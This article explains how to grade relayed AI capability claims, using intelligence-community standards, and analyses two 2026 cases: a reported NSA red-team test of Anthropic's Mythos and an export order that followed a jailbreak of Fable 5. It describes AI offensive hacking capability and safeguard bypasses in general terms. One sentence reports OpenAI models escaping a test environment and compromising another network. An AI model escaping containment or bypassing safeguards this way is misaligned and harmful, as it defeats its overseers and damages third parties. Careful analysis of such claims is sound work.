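# Evidence standards for AI capability claims relayed by officials and intelligence agencies

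## Relayed capability claims and how to grade them

A capability claim is a statement that a system, weapon or group can do a particular thing, for example that a missile can reach a certain city, a laboratory can make a certain toxin, or an AI model can break into a bank's network. Governments base policy on such claims, and officials and AI companies now make many of them about AI. The public often hears these claims without seeing the evidence for them.

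Most people who hear a capability claim hear it from someone who did not observe the capability. This makes it a relayed claim, and the people and documents between the observation and the reader form a relay chain. Suppose the owner of an office building hires two testers to break in. They start in the lobby with a cleaner's badge, reach the server room in 40 minutes, and write a thirty-page report. The head of security summarizes the report on one slide. The owner mentions the slide to a tenant over lunch, and the tenant warns his staff that burglars can get to their servers in 40 minutes. Nobody lied, and the 40 minutes is accurate, but the staff were not told that the testers had a badge, which they would need to know to decide how worried to be.

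Outsiders usually can't check a relayed claim about weapons or AI by reading the original report, for reasons that have little to do with whether the claim is true. A full account of an attack on a government network would also serve as a guide for the next attacker. Intelligence agencies also have sources to protect, since a minister who reads a quotation from his own office learns that someone there is leaking information. In the United States, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, requires them to remove sourcing information from an analysis before publishing it. A milder restriction applies to a "tearline", a less secret version of a report written for wider circulation. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) tells analysts to write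 tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects sources and methods, so they may leave out the details a sceptic would most like to check.

AI companies have their own reasons to withhold evidence. Publishing every software flaw a model had found before anyone repaired them would help attackers, and companies don't want competitors to learn how they build and test their models. They can also have a commercial motive to overstate or understate a model's capabilities depending on the audience, since a model that seems very powerful may please investors but alarm regulators.

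None of this counts for or against any particular claim, because people who can't see the evidence can't tell whether it is strong or weak.

### Grading the source and the statement separately

Intelligence services have the same problem internally, since their analysts haven't met the informants either. NATO members grade each report with a letter and a number. The letter rates source reliability, which is how far the source has earned trust in the past. The number rates information credibility, which is how well a particular statement fits other evidence. Each is judged independently of the other. The labels below come from *Admiralty Scale*, a version of the system for use in software.

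| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Any letter can go with any number, not only the one in its row. The letter depends largely on the source's track record. *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces the wording of a US Army field manual, in which a B source leaves minor doubts and has a history of mostly valid information, while an E source has a history of invalid information. An F means that the grader knows too little to judge the source, not that the source is worse than an E, so a first-time informant gets an F whether or not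 he is honest.

Suppose a locksmith who has given the police good tips about burglaries for six years, with one mistake, tells an officer that a local gang can open a certain brand of electronic lock in under a minute. His record earns him a B. The lock's design makes the trick conceivable, but no other source has mentioned it and nobody has found the gang's equipment, so the statement gets a 3, possibly true, and the report is filed as B3. If the police later seize a device from the gang and it opens the lock, the number rises to 1 and the letter stays B. If instead three more people come forward with the same story, but all three heard it from the locksmith, the grade stays B3, because a 1 requires *independent* confirmation.

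Suppose instead that the locksmith only heard about the trick from a cousin. The B is then the wrong grade, because the locksmith's good record covers things he saw himself, and the officer knows nothing about the cousin. The easiest mistake to make with relayed claims is to grade the speaker, who may be eminent and honest, when the person who made the observation is four links back in the chain.

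Tastes Of History, a history website that explains the scale, advises marking a source down when the subject is technical and the source's expertise is unknown. It grades a report A6 when the source is extremely trusted but nobody can confirm or refute the report. Many capability claims, as they reach the public, would get an A6 at best.

### Directive 203 and the seven bands

The two-part grade applies to single reports. When American analysts combine many reports into a judgment, they work under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. The standards date from 2007, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons.

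Analysis has to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also has to meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which are working rules for the written product. Several of them bear directly on capability claims:

- Analysts describe the quality of their sources, including a source's access, motives, expertise and possible bias, and the chance that somebody is deceiving them.
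- They keep the underlying intelligence visibly separate from their own assumptions and judgments. Where an argument hangs on an assumption, they state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.
- They assess plausible alternative explanations.
- They explain whether a judgment differs from what they published before, and why.

The other five standards cover uncertainty, relevance to the reader, clear argument, accuracy, and the use of charts and images. Under the accuracy standard, analysts are not to avoid a hard judgment for fear of being wrong.

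ODNI set a fixed vocabulary for expressing uncertainty. Analysts state a probability with a term from one of two sets, and each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
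| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Some of these ranges are wider than ordinary usage suggests. "Unlikely" extends to 45 per cent, so an analyst who calls it unlikely that a group can build a weapon may think the odds are close to even. No term covers zero or 100 per cent. Because the terms have numerical ranges, anyone with the records can check whether what analysts called "likely" came true 55 to 80 per cent of the time. The match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

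ICD 203 distinguishes probability from analytic confidence, but news reports often conflate them. Probability is how likely the event is, while analytic confidence depends on how good the evidence behind the judgment is. An analyst might give a "roughly even chance" (about 50 per cent) both to heads on a coin that somebody has tossed ten thousand times and to one boxer beating another when the analyst has never seen either fight. The analyst can have high confidence in the first judgment but should have low confidence in the second, because a single new fact, such as a broken hand, would change the probability a lot.

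Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. "High confidence" sounds like "very probable", yet an analyst can have high confidence that something is very unlikely. On the locksmith's tip, an analyst would write something like: "It is likely that the gang can open the lock. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one informant." The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so one agency's "moderate" may not match another's.

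A former analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the seven-band framework. Analysts just wrote "likely" or "unlikely". The former analyst proposes four bands, on the ground that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That overstates the precision required, since most of the seven bands are 10 to 25 points wide. The account of practice is one person's recollection, but it is a reason not to assume that an official's "likely" means the table's 55 to 80 per cent.

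A larger gap is that ICD 203 binds intelligence agencies in their analytic products, but not a senator at a hearing, a minister on television, a company's press office or whoever leaks a document. An agency can state a judgment carefully, with its probability, confidence level and assumptions, and whoever relays it next can drop all three.

### What Directive 206 asks for

The companion directive, ICD 206, has agencies remove sourcing before publication, but in classified reports it has nearly the opposite effect. ODNI requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source, with enough detail for a cleared reader to find the original. The endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. This directly addresses relay chains, because analysts should cite the informant's report rather than a briefing that quoted a memo quoting it.

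Two further devices help readers weigh the sources listed in the endnotes. A source descriptor is a short note on factors that affect one source's quality, such as its access, age and possible bias. A source summary statement covers the sources together. It describes their strengths and weaknesses, identifies which matter most to the key judgments, and notes which confirm or contradict one another. ODNI strongly encourages this statement but does not require it. In a crisis, an agency may send out the analysis first but must reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days.

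Readers with a clearance and the public both get the judgment, but only readers with a clearance get the means to check it. A published source summary statement, even a vague one, would probably help outside readers more than any other single paragraph.

The texts of ICD 203 and ICD 206 do not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The U.S. Intelligence Community's public summary, *IC Analytic Standards*, gives June 2023 as the latest approval date for ICD 203. The Federation of American Scientists' independent list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still dates ICD 206 to January 2015, and the only recent addition is a December 2024 supplement on citing public and commercial material. The same list gives ICD 203 its 2015 date and omits the later technical amendments, so a small change might not appear there. The official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, which ODNI has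 since archived, has a notice announcing a review of intelligence policies for compliance with "Executive direction".

In December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) required an annual survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity. It also made training on the ICD 203 standards a separate course, which must cover how to report bias or politicisation. Section 603 of a bill pending in August 2026 would write ICD 203 into statute, so that a future director could not simply rescind it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

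### Threat models and test conditions

Grades and probability bands help readers decide whether to believe a claim. They help less with understanding what the claim means if it is true, which is often harder for capability claims. The tenant's staff could have got the 40-minute figure from an A1 source and still misunderstood it.

They lacked a threat model, a description of who attacks what, from which starting point, with what resources and to what end. An office building has several. A thief off the street wants laptops and has ten minutes. A dismissed employee wants the client files and still has a working badge. A foreign intelligence service wants to copy one disk unnoticed and can afford to rent the third floor for a year. A strong front door stops the thief but not the former employee or the intelligence service.

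The two testers were a red team, meaning people whom a system's owner authorises to attack it so that the owner can repair it. Their result applies to a threat model only to the extent that the test resembled it. That depends on the test conditions, which are the facts about a test that determine what its result means.

| Test condition | In the burglary test |
|---|---|
| Starting access | Did the testers begin on the pavement, or in the lobby with a cleaner's badge? |
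| Information supplied | Had the owner given them floor plans and the guards' rota? |
| Time | Do the 40 minutes include the three weeks they spent watching the building? |
| Human help | Did an employee hold a door, or point them to the right corridor? |
| Tools | Did they carry a bent wire, or a lock-opening device that few burglars could buy? |
| Attempts | Did they get in on the first night, or on one night out of fifty? |
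| Defenders | Were guards on duty, with the alarm on and permission to intervene? |
| Measure of success | Does "in" mean past the front door, at the servers, or out again with a disk? |
| Baseline | How long would an ordinary burglar with a crowbar have taken? |

A capability test can be fair even if the testers get a head start. Suppose a building's owner hires people to try to break in. An owner who worries about dismissed employees should give the testers a badge, and one who is paying by the day may do so to avoid paying for the time they would take to steal it. But someone who relays the result without mentioning the badge overstates what the testers did. A test can also understate the risk. If the testers failed with only one evening and a bent wire, the owner has learned little about what a patient gang could do.

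People tend to forget the baseline, perhaps because it isn't part of the attack. Suppose testers broke into a building in 40 minutes using a new gadget. If burglars with crowbars take 45, the gadget makes little difference, and the building was already vulnerable. With AI, this difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that attempts the same task without the system, which a demonstration that the system can help does not provide.

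Claims about computer security also require a distinction between vulnerabilities and exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that could let an attacker in, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. In the office building, a fourth-floor window with a broken latch is a vulnerability, and the exploit is the whole procedure for reaching the window, opening it and avoiding the camera. Many vulnerabilities never lead to a working exploit, just as the window may only open into a cupboard with a locked steel door. In software, a flaw that lets an outsider crash a program may not let them take control of it, and finding out can take more work than finding the flaw. Somebody who reports that a tool "found 300 vulnerabilities" has therefore not said how many exploits there are, and there could be 200 or none. Even a working exploit may give an intruder only limited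 access, like reaching the fourth-floor corridor when the server room is two floors down behind a different lock.

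## The NSA test and the senator's sentence, June 2026

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told a Senate hearing that Mythos, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so "not in weeks but in hours". Warner had not seen this himself and attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd. Rudd runs both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks, and Cyber Command, the military's command for computer warfare. Ten days later people on social media were saying that the NSA had confirmed a breach. By 23 June anonymous officials had told reporters that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that finding flaws within hours did not mean exploiting them.

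A test of some kind took place, and the model probably found serious flaws quickly. But most of what an outsider would need to judge the result is still secret, and several details that people now repeat about the test have no visible source.

### How the NSA came to have Mythos

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The company thought the model was too good at hacking for general release, so it gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let defenders fix important software before attackers had a similar tool. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries eventually took part.

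The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had moved in February to cut off Anthropic and make its own suppliers do the same. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) nonetheless cited two people who said that the agency was using Mythos Preview. Axios could not establish what the agency was using it for, only that *other* organisations with access mostly scanned their own systems for exploitable flaws. The CyberSec Guru's blog post *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) sorts the evidence on the whole affair better than most newspapers did, but it misreports Axios as saying that the NSA itself used the model mainly to scan its own environments.

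By early June, the NSA was also reported to be using Mythos in offensive operations. According to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026), Anthropic engineers working inside the agency appeared to be customising the model, though their role in live missions was unclear. WinBuzzer treats all this as reported but not confirmed. If the report is right, it also matters for the test, because a customised model with Anthropic engineers on site may do better than the one an ordinary customer gets.

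### What Warner was arguing for

Warner brought up the NSA while arguing about regulation. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that allowed AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models before release. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the order to Warner in person the next day, saying it struck a good balance between innovation and safety. Warner did not think a voluntary scheme was enough.

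Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* has the longest quotation of Warner's remarks in circulation. Warner says "thank God it was Anthropic", gives the line about classified systems, and says that voluntary testing won't solve the problem if the country has to rely on "a less ethical CEO". He used the break-in as an illustration. His argument depends on a model being dangerous enough that somebody other than its maker should check it before release, and it works about equally well if the break-in took days or if the testers started inside the network. So he had little reason to go into the test conditions. He also may not have known them, or may have been unable to repeat them in public.

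In that quotation, the head of the NSA "came and said" it, which could mean he told Warner alone or a group of senators. Either is plausible, since Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA.

Nobody at the hearing was in a position to correct him. The Senate Banking Committee held it in open session, and its notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, none from the NSA: one from a technology industry association, two from think tanks and one from AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry.

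### From The Economist to "NSA confirms"

The remark got little attention for three days. On 14 June it appeared in The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), an article about the 12 June order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The article compared AI with encryption, which America had also once tried to keep from foreigners, and used Warner's sentence to show that AI is far more powerful. It correctly attributed the sentence to Warner quoting Rudd, but left out Warner's argument about testing and added no caveats. It therefore presented the claim as a plain measure of what Mythos can do, while discussing why a government might want to restrict the model.

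The sentence spread on social media over the weekend of 20 and 21 June and lost its attribution to Warner. Virtual Uncle describes a screenshot with the caption "BREAKING: NSA confirms". Other posts referred to "classified test systems", which at least hinted at an exercise, although Warner hadn't mentioned one.

Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who wrote the article, then warned people on X not to take the line literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes his posts. "It surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", he wrote, and he called it "a mistake not to have added caveats". He had quoted Warner accurately, and it was decent of him to post the warning. But "surely" marks an informed guess about what such a test must have involved. At that point, Joshi had no account of it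 from anyone who knew.

Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, told Straight Arrow that clarifications like Joshi's often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim. She was speaking from general experience, and nobody seems to have counted the posts in this case.

### What the two officials corrected

Joshi had been guessing, but a US official soon told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work with Mythos was part of a red-team effort to test the security of internal networks. Joshi posted this on X, adding that Rudd had indeed used the "hours, not weeks" wording. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported on the post, and The New York Times then gave details of how the NSA had lost access to the model.

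The correction is oddly incomplete. The official confirmed "hours" and added that there was a red team, which Warner had never denied, but did not say what he had misunderstood. It could have been "broke into", "almost all", or whose systems they were, and each would change the meaning considerably.

On 23 June an anonymous official gave a fuller account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on a testing exercise through Project Glasswing. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

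If that's accurate, "broke into" is the phrase most likely to be wrong. Finding a weakness in a network is different from using it to get inside, and a tester's "we found a way in" can easily become "it broke in" after being relayed by two people who don't test networks for a living. Warner is a politician. Rudd, as The CyberSec Guru points out, spent his career in special operations rather than signals intelligence, and Senator Ron Wyden opposed his appointment partly for that reason. Rudd had been in the job for about three months. This makes him a weaker source on the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit, though not a bad source on what his staff told him.

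The official's wording falls short of a full denial, though. Under that wording, the testers could still have exploited some of the flaws on the second day, or a few of them on the first. Neither official directly addressed the phrase "almost all".

A reader also can't safely count the two officials as two sources, because neither is named and they may be the same person. Both spoke while an alarming story about the government's own secret networks was spreading worldwide, which gave the government a motive to calm people down. On the scale that intelligence services use to grade single statements, "Mythos found flaws in classified systems within hours" now deserves about a 2, probably true. "Mythos broke into almost all classified systems within hours" deserves a 4, doubtful, though a reader could fairly refuse to grade it at all.

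### Errors in the retelling

Many people who repeated the story changed it, mostly in ways that look minor until one tries to draw a conclusion from them.

Press coverage changed whose systems were meant. "Our classified systems", from a senator, most naturally means those of the US government. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* describes them as the NSA's and attributes the quotation directly to Rudd. Straight Arrow also wrote of "the NSA's classified systems" while debunking the breach. Rudd's own "our", if he used the word, could have meant either, since his agency helps to protect other departments' networks as well as its own.

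IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* also changed the denominator of "almost all", saying that Mythos had penetrated nearly every classified system "it was tested against". That would be true if the red team tried five systems and had some success with four, but it wouldn't show anything about the hundreds of systems the team never tested. This version may well be closer to what Rudd meant, but Warner didn't say it. The outlet's later article, *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, says Rudd described "authorised testing" in a private briefing, which also goes beyond what Warner said.

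Henderson's summary, *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours*, made a more damaging error by dating the red-team exercise to 11 June, the date of the hearing. No date for the test is public. Anyone relying on the summary would conclude that the NSA tested the model on Thursday and the government restricted it on Friday, which would suggest that the test prompted the restriction.

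The model's name and other details also changed in the coverage. Warner said "Mythos", but the headline of Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* specifies Mythos 5. VPN Central's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test* (2026) attributes both the name Mythos 5 and an authorised red-team test to The Economist, but neither is in The Economist's sentence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems* calls Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs, a "restricted government initiative". BestHub's *NSA Director Claims Anthropic’s Mythos Cracked Nearly All Classified Systems in Hours* describes the open hearing, which anyone could watch online, as a closed-door briefing.

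Sceptics also made things up, or at least filled gaps with more confidence than the evidence supported. Virtual Uncle correctly said that no agency had confirmed anything, but then offered as "the credible reading" that the NSA had run Mythos against replicas of its networks. BestHub repeated this as the most plausible scenario. Neither official mentioned replicas. One spoke of internal networks and the other of vulnerabilities in government systems, which sounds more like real systems. Virtual Uncle also attributes to Warner an analogy between AI and encryption that follows The Economist's own paragraph so closely that it probably came from there.

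The table compares the main versions. The people who ran the test are at step zero, and Rudd is at least one step away, assuming somebody briefed him.

| Who spoke | Steps from the test, at least | What the version added or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rudd, before 11 June | 1 | "Hours, not weeks", according to one official; the rest of his wording is not public |
| Warner, 11 June | 2 | "Broke into almost all"; no red team, starting access or human help |
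| The Economist, 14 June | 3 | Lost the argument for mandatory testing; gained a place in an article on export limits |
| Social media posts, 20–21 June | 4 | "NSA confirms"; lost Warner |
| Tom's Hardware | 4 | The systems became the NSA's, and Rudd spoke directly |
| IBTimes UK, 21 June | 3 | "Almost all" became nearly all of those tested |
| Henderson | 5 | The hearing's date became the test's date |
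| Official quoted by Joshi | Unknown | Added the red team and "misunderstood"; did not specify the misunderstanding |
| Official quoted by Associated Press, 23 June | Unknown | Vulnerabilities found within hours, not necessarily exploited; added Project Glasswing |

How soon an account appeared after the test is a poor guide to its accuracy in this case. The Associated Press story came out twelve days after the hearing and is the best public account, because its reporter looked for new information about the test. Most of the others relied on Warner's sentence.

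### What is known about the test conditions

The red teams' starting access probably matters most. Governments keep classified networks apart from the public internet, so an attacker can't just start from a laptop in another country. The official who spoke to Joshi referred to internal networks, and later press accounts said the red teams began inside isolated systems. If so, the test models an insider, or a spy who already has a foothold. The NSA does face that threat. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large number of its secret files in 2013. But it is very different from a stranger with a subscription getting into the Pentagon, which is roughly what the viral posts implied.

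It is unknown how much of the work people did. "This tool broke into" suggests that the model worked alone, but the people on the red team might have picked the targets, steered the model, thrown out its false alarms and finished the difficult steps themselves. The official cited by the Associated Press said that Anthropic had "teamed up" with the agencies, but not whether its staff took part in the testing. Warner's sentence doesn't distinguish between Mythos helping an expert work, say, five times faster and Mythos needing no expert.

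As with the 40 minutes in the burglary test, nobody has said when the timing behind "hours" started. It may have covered only the model's running time, after weeks spent getting permission, installing the model on a secret network and describing the network to it.

The phrase "not in weeks" is the only hint of a baseline. Straight Arrow took it to mean that a team of people would have needed far longer. That is a natural reading, but no official has said who takes weeks, or to do what. If a normal red-team exercise takes three weeks including planning and the final report, comparing it with a few hours of scanning is unfair to the humans.

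There is also no comparison with other software. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter asking the government to lift its order on Anthropic's models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The letter was arguing for a policy change and wasn't about the NSA's test. Still, if an older model would have found the same flaws in an afternoon, the result mostly reflects how poorly secured the networks were.

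It is also unclear whether the NSA test used Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 after the order of 12 June, and Joshi's official said that the red teams had lost their access because it came through Project Glasswing. Some early Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview throughout, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The CyberSec Guru, so the red teams may well have been working with Mythos 5 by mid-June. But the NSA had had Preview since April at the latest, while Fable 5, the limited public version of Mythos 5, came out only two days before Warner spoke, and Rudd had already described the result by then. Preview seems more likely, but nobody has said so on the record.

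No official has disclosed how many systems the testers tried, what kind they were, or what documentation the model received. It is also unknown how many attempts failed and whether anyone was defending the networks.

### Reasons to worry anyway

The narrow version of the claim is still bad news, because a model found flaws within hours in networks that a rich government tries hard to protect. An adversary with a similar model and one cooperative employee could presumably do the same, and would not report the flaws. If anything, the experts' letter makes this worse, because restricting Mythos doesn't remove the danger if Mythos isn't unique.

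Classified networks also run partly on the same software as everyone else's. In November 2026, the NSA's internal classified network suffered outages over two days, and the agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outages to maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). Nobody has connected the outages with Mythos, and it was unclear whether an AI or a person had found the flaw behind the maintenance. Still, the incident makes the NSA result easier to believe, because a model that can find flaws in ordinary software will find some on secret networks too. It also suggests that repairs can be slow and disruptive even when flaws are found quickly.

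People who had seen more than the public were also worried. Officials said the results had struck the agency's analysts, and Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee who had been briefed, called the matter very serious. Specialists who break into networks for a living are hard to impress, so their reaction is some evidence, but it doesn't show how many systems were involved or how much humans helped.

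On 22 June, at the height of the argument about Warner's sentence, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI models, the most advanced ones, could sharply change the threat from cyberattacks within "months, not years" by helping both attackers and defenders move faster. The alliance was forecasting the effect of a whole class of models on everybody's networks, so its warning doesn't corroborate Warner's claim, despite the similarity to "not in weeks but in hours". The forecast could be right even if Warner had misheard what he was told. Defense One's account of it includes no probability or confidence level.

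### The sentence as an explanation for the export order

Warner spoke on a Thursday, and the government's order reached Anthropic the next day. Several writers linked the two. Henderson wrote that the NSA result had "recast" the order as a response to autonomous hacking ability, and Tom's Hardware presented the claim as shedding light on the ban. Virtual Uncle gave the fullest argument. The government's stated worry was a jailbreak, a way of talking a model past its safeguards. Virtual Uncle argued that the real concern must have been the model's skill at finding flaws, because a company can patch a jailbreak but can't patch that skill.

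That guess about motive is coherent, and the NSA's findings may well have made officials more nervous in general, but there is little evidence of a direct link. Anthropic's public statement on the order, as The CyberSec Guru summarises it, describes a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 and doesn't mention an NSA test. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the government already knew the result when a senator mentioned it. Rudd knew before 11 June, possibly weeks before.

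Senator Mark Warner himself doesn't seem to have made the connection. On 4 August he and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its handling of AI models, in a letter published with his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They attributed the June order to an undisclosed security concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". Their "dramatic example" of the danger was a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised another company's network.

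In their August letter, Warner and his co-signers asked the administration to publish its standards for judging a model too risky. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Warner had made much the same case in June, when the NSA's result was his best evidence, but the letter doesn't mention that result. He may have accepted the correction, his co-signers may not have wanted to vouch for something they hadn't heard from Rudd, or somebody may have pointed out that the details were classified.

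## The export order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 11 June 2026, the head of Amazon told the US Treasury Secretary that his researchers had found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, an AI model Anthropic had released two days earlier. The next evening, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

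Officials published neither the order's text nor their reasons when they issued it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out. Nearly everything outsiders know comes from leaked copies, anonymous officials and Anthropic, which wanted its models available again.

### From Amazon to the Commerce Department

Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but its extra safeguards made it refuse a wide range of security work. Amazon's researchers found they could get Fable 5 to do some of that work.

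*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon first told Anthropic about the finding. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's best models, not only Anthropic's. This version comes from two people familiar with Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and has a strong reason to make Jassy's mention of the finding look unplanned.

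Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate process, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report and at least five other companies also called. Nobody has named the other companies or said what they knew. Their calls would be strong confirmation if each company had found a problem independently, but would add no evidence if they had all heard about Amazon's finding. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then called a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

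A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the letter meant taking the models offline and rang Lutnick that night. A US official told Axios that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). So the restriction on foreigners was, at least for Lutnick, a way to shut the models down altogether.

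The order also used the law in an unusual way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had long told companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

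### Who had seen the evidence

Two news agencies obtained Lutnick's letter and described it differently. Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Both descriptions seem fair, because Lutnick named the general danger that his legal power covers but cited no facts showing that these models posed it.

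Anthropic made the same complaint that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of one narrow bypass. The company had also read a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It was probably right, but it was inferring the government's concern from a document that someone else had written.

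| Who | What they had seen by mid-June | Their stake |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | The tests themselves | Their employer part-owns Anthropic |
| Government officials | Amazon's report, and possibly results of their own tests | Defending the order |
| Anthropic | Amazon's report, and a spoken account of the government's evidence | Wanted its models back, and was preparing to sell shares to the public |
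| Katie Moussouris | Amazon's report, from Anthropic | Long-standing opponent of broad controls on security tools |
| David Sacks | What people inside and outside government told him | Adviser to President Trump |
| Signatories of the open letter | Not the report, according to Moussouris | Many defend networks for a living |

Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and she created the Pentagon's first scheme for paying outsiders to find them. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears "to be the only outside expert who has actually read the paper". She found nothing in the paper beyond ordinary defensive work, and argued that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software.

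She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic, an interested party, chose her and could have looked for someone else if she had been alarmed. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defenders, so her verdict on this order was predictable. Her description of the tests is stronger evidence than her verdict, because Amazon could contradict it. She says the researchers used software with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. If that's right, the report contained no evidence that the bypass let anyone discover a previously unknown flaw.

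On 12 June, Anthropic described a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had already told reporters that this kind of "proof of concept" seemed to be what alarmed the White House. Anthropic's first statement may therefore have left out what officials cared about most.

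Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on X. He presented it as what he believed to be true after a number of conversations, so his account is secondhand. In that account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from the full abilities of Mythos. Sacks said officials asked Amodei to repair the model or withdraw it, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei declined.

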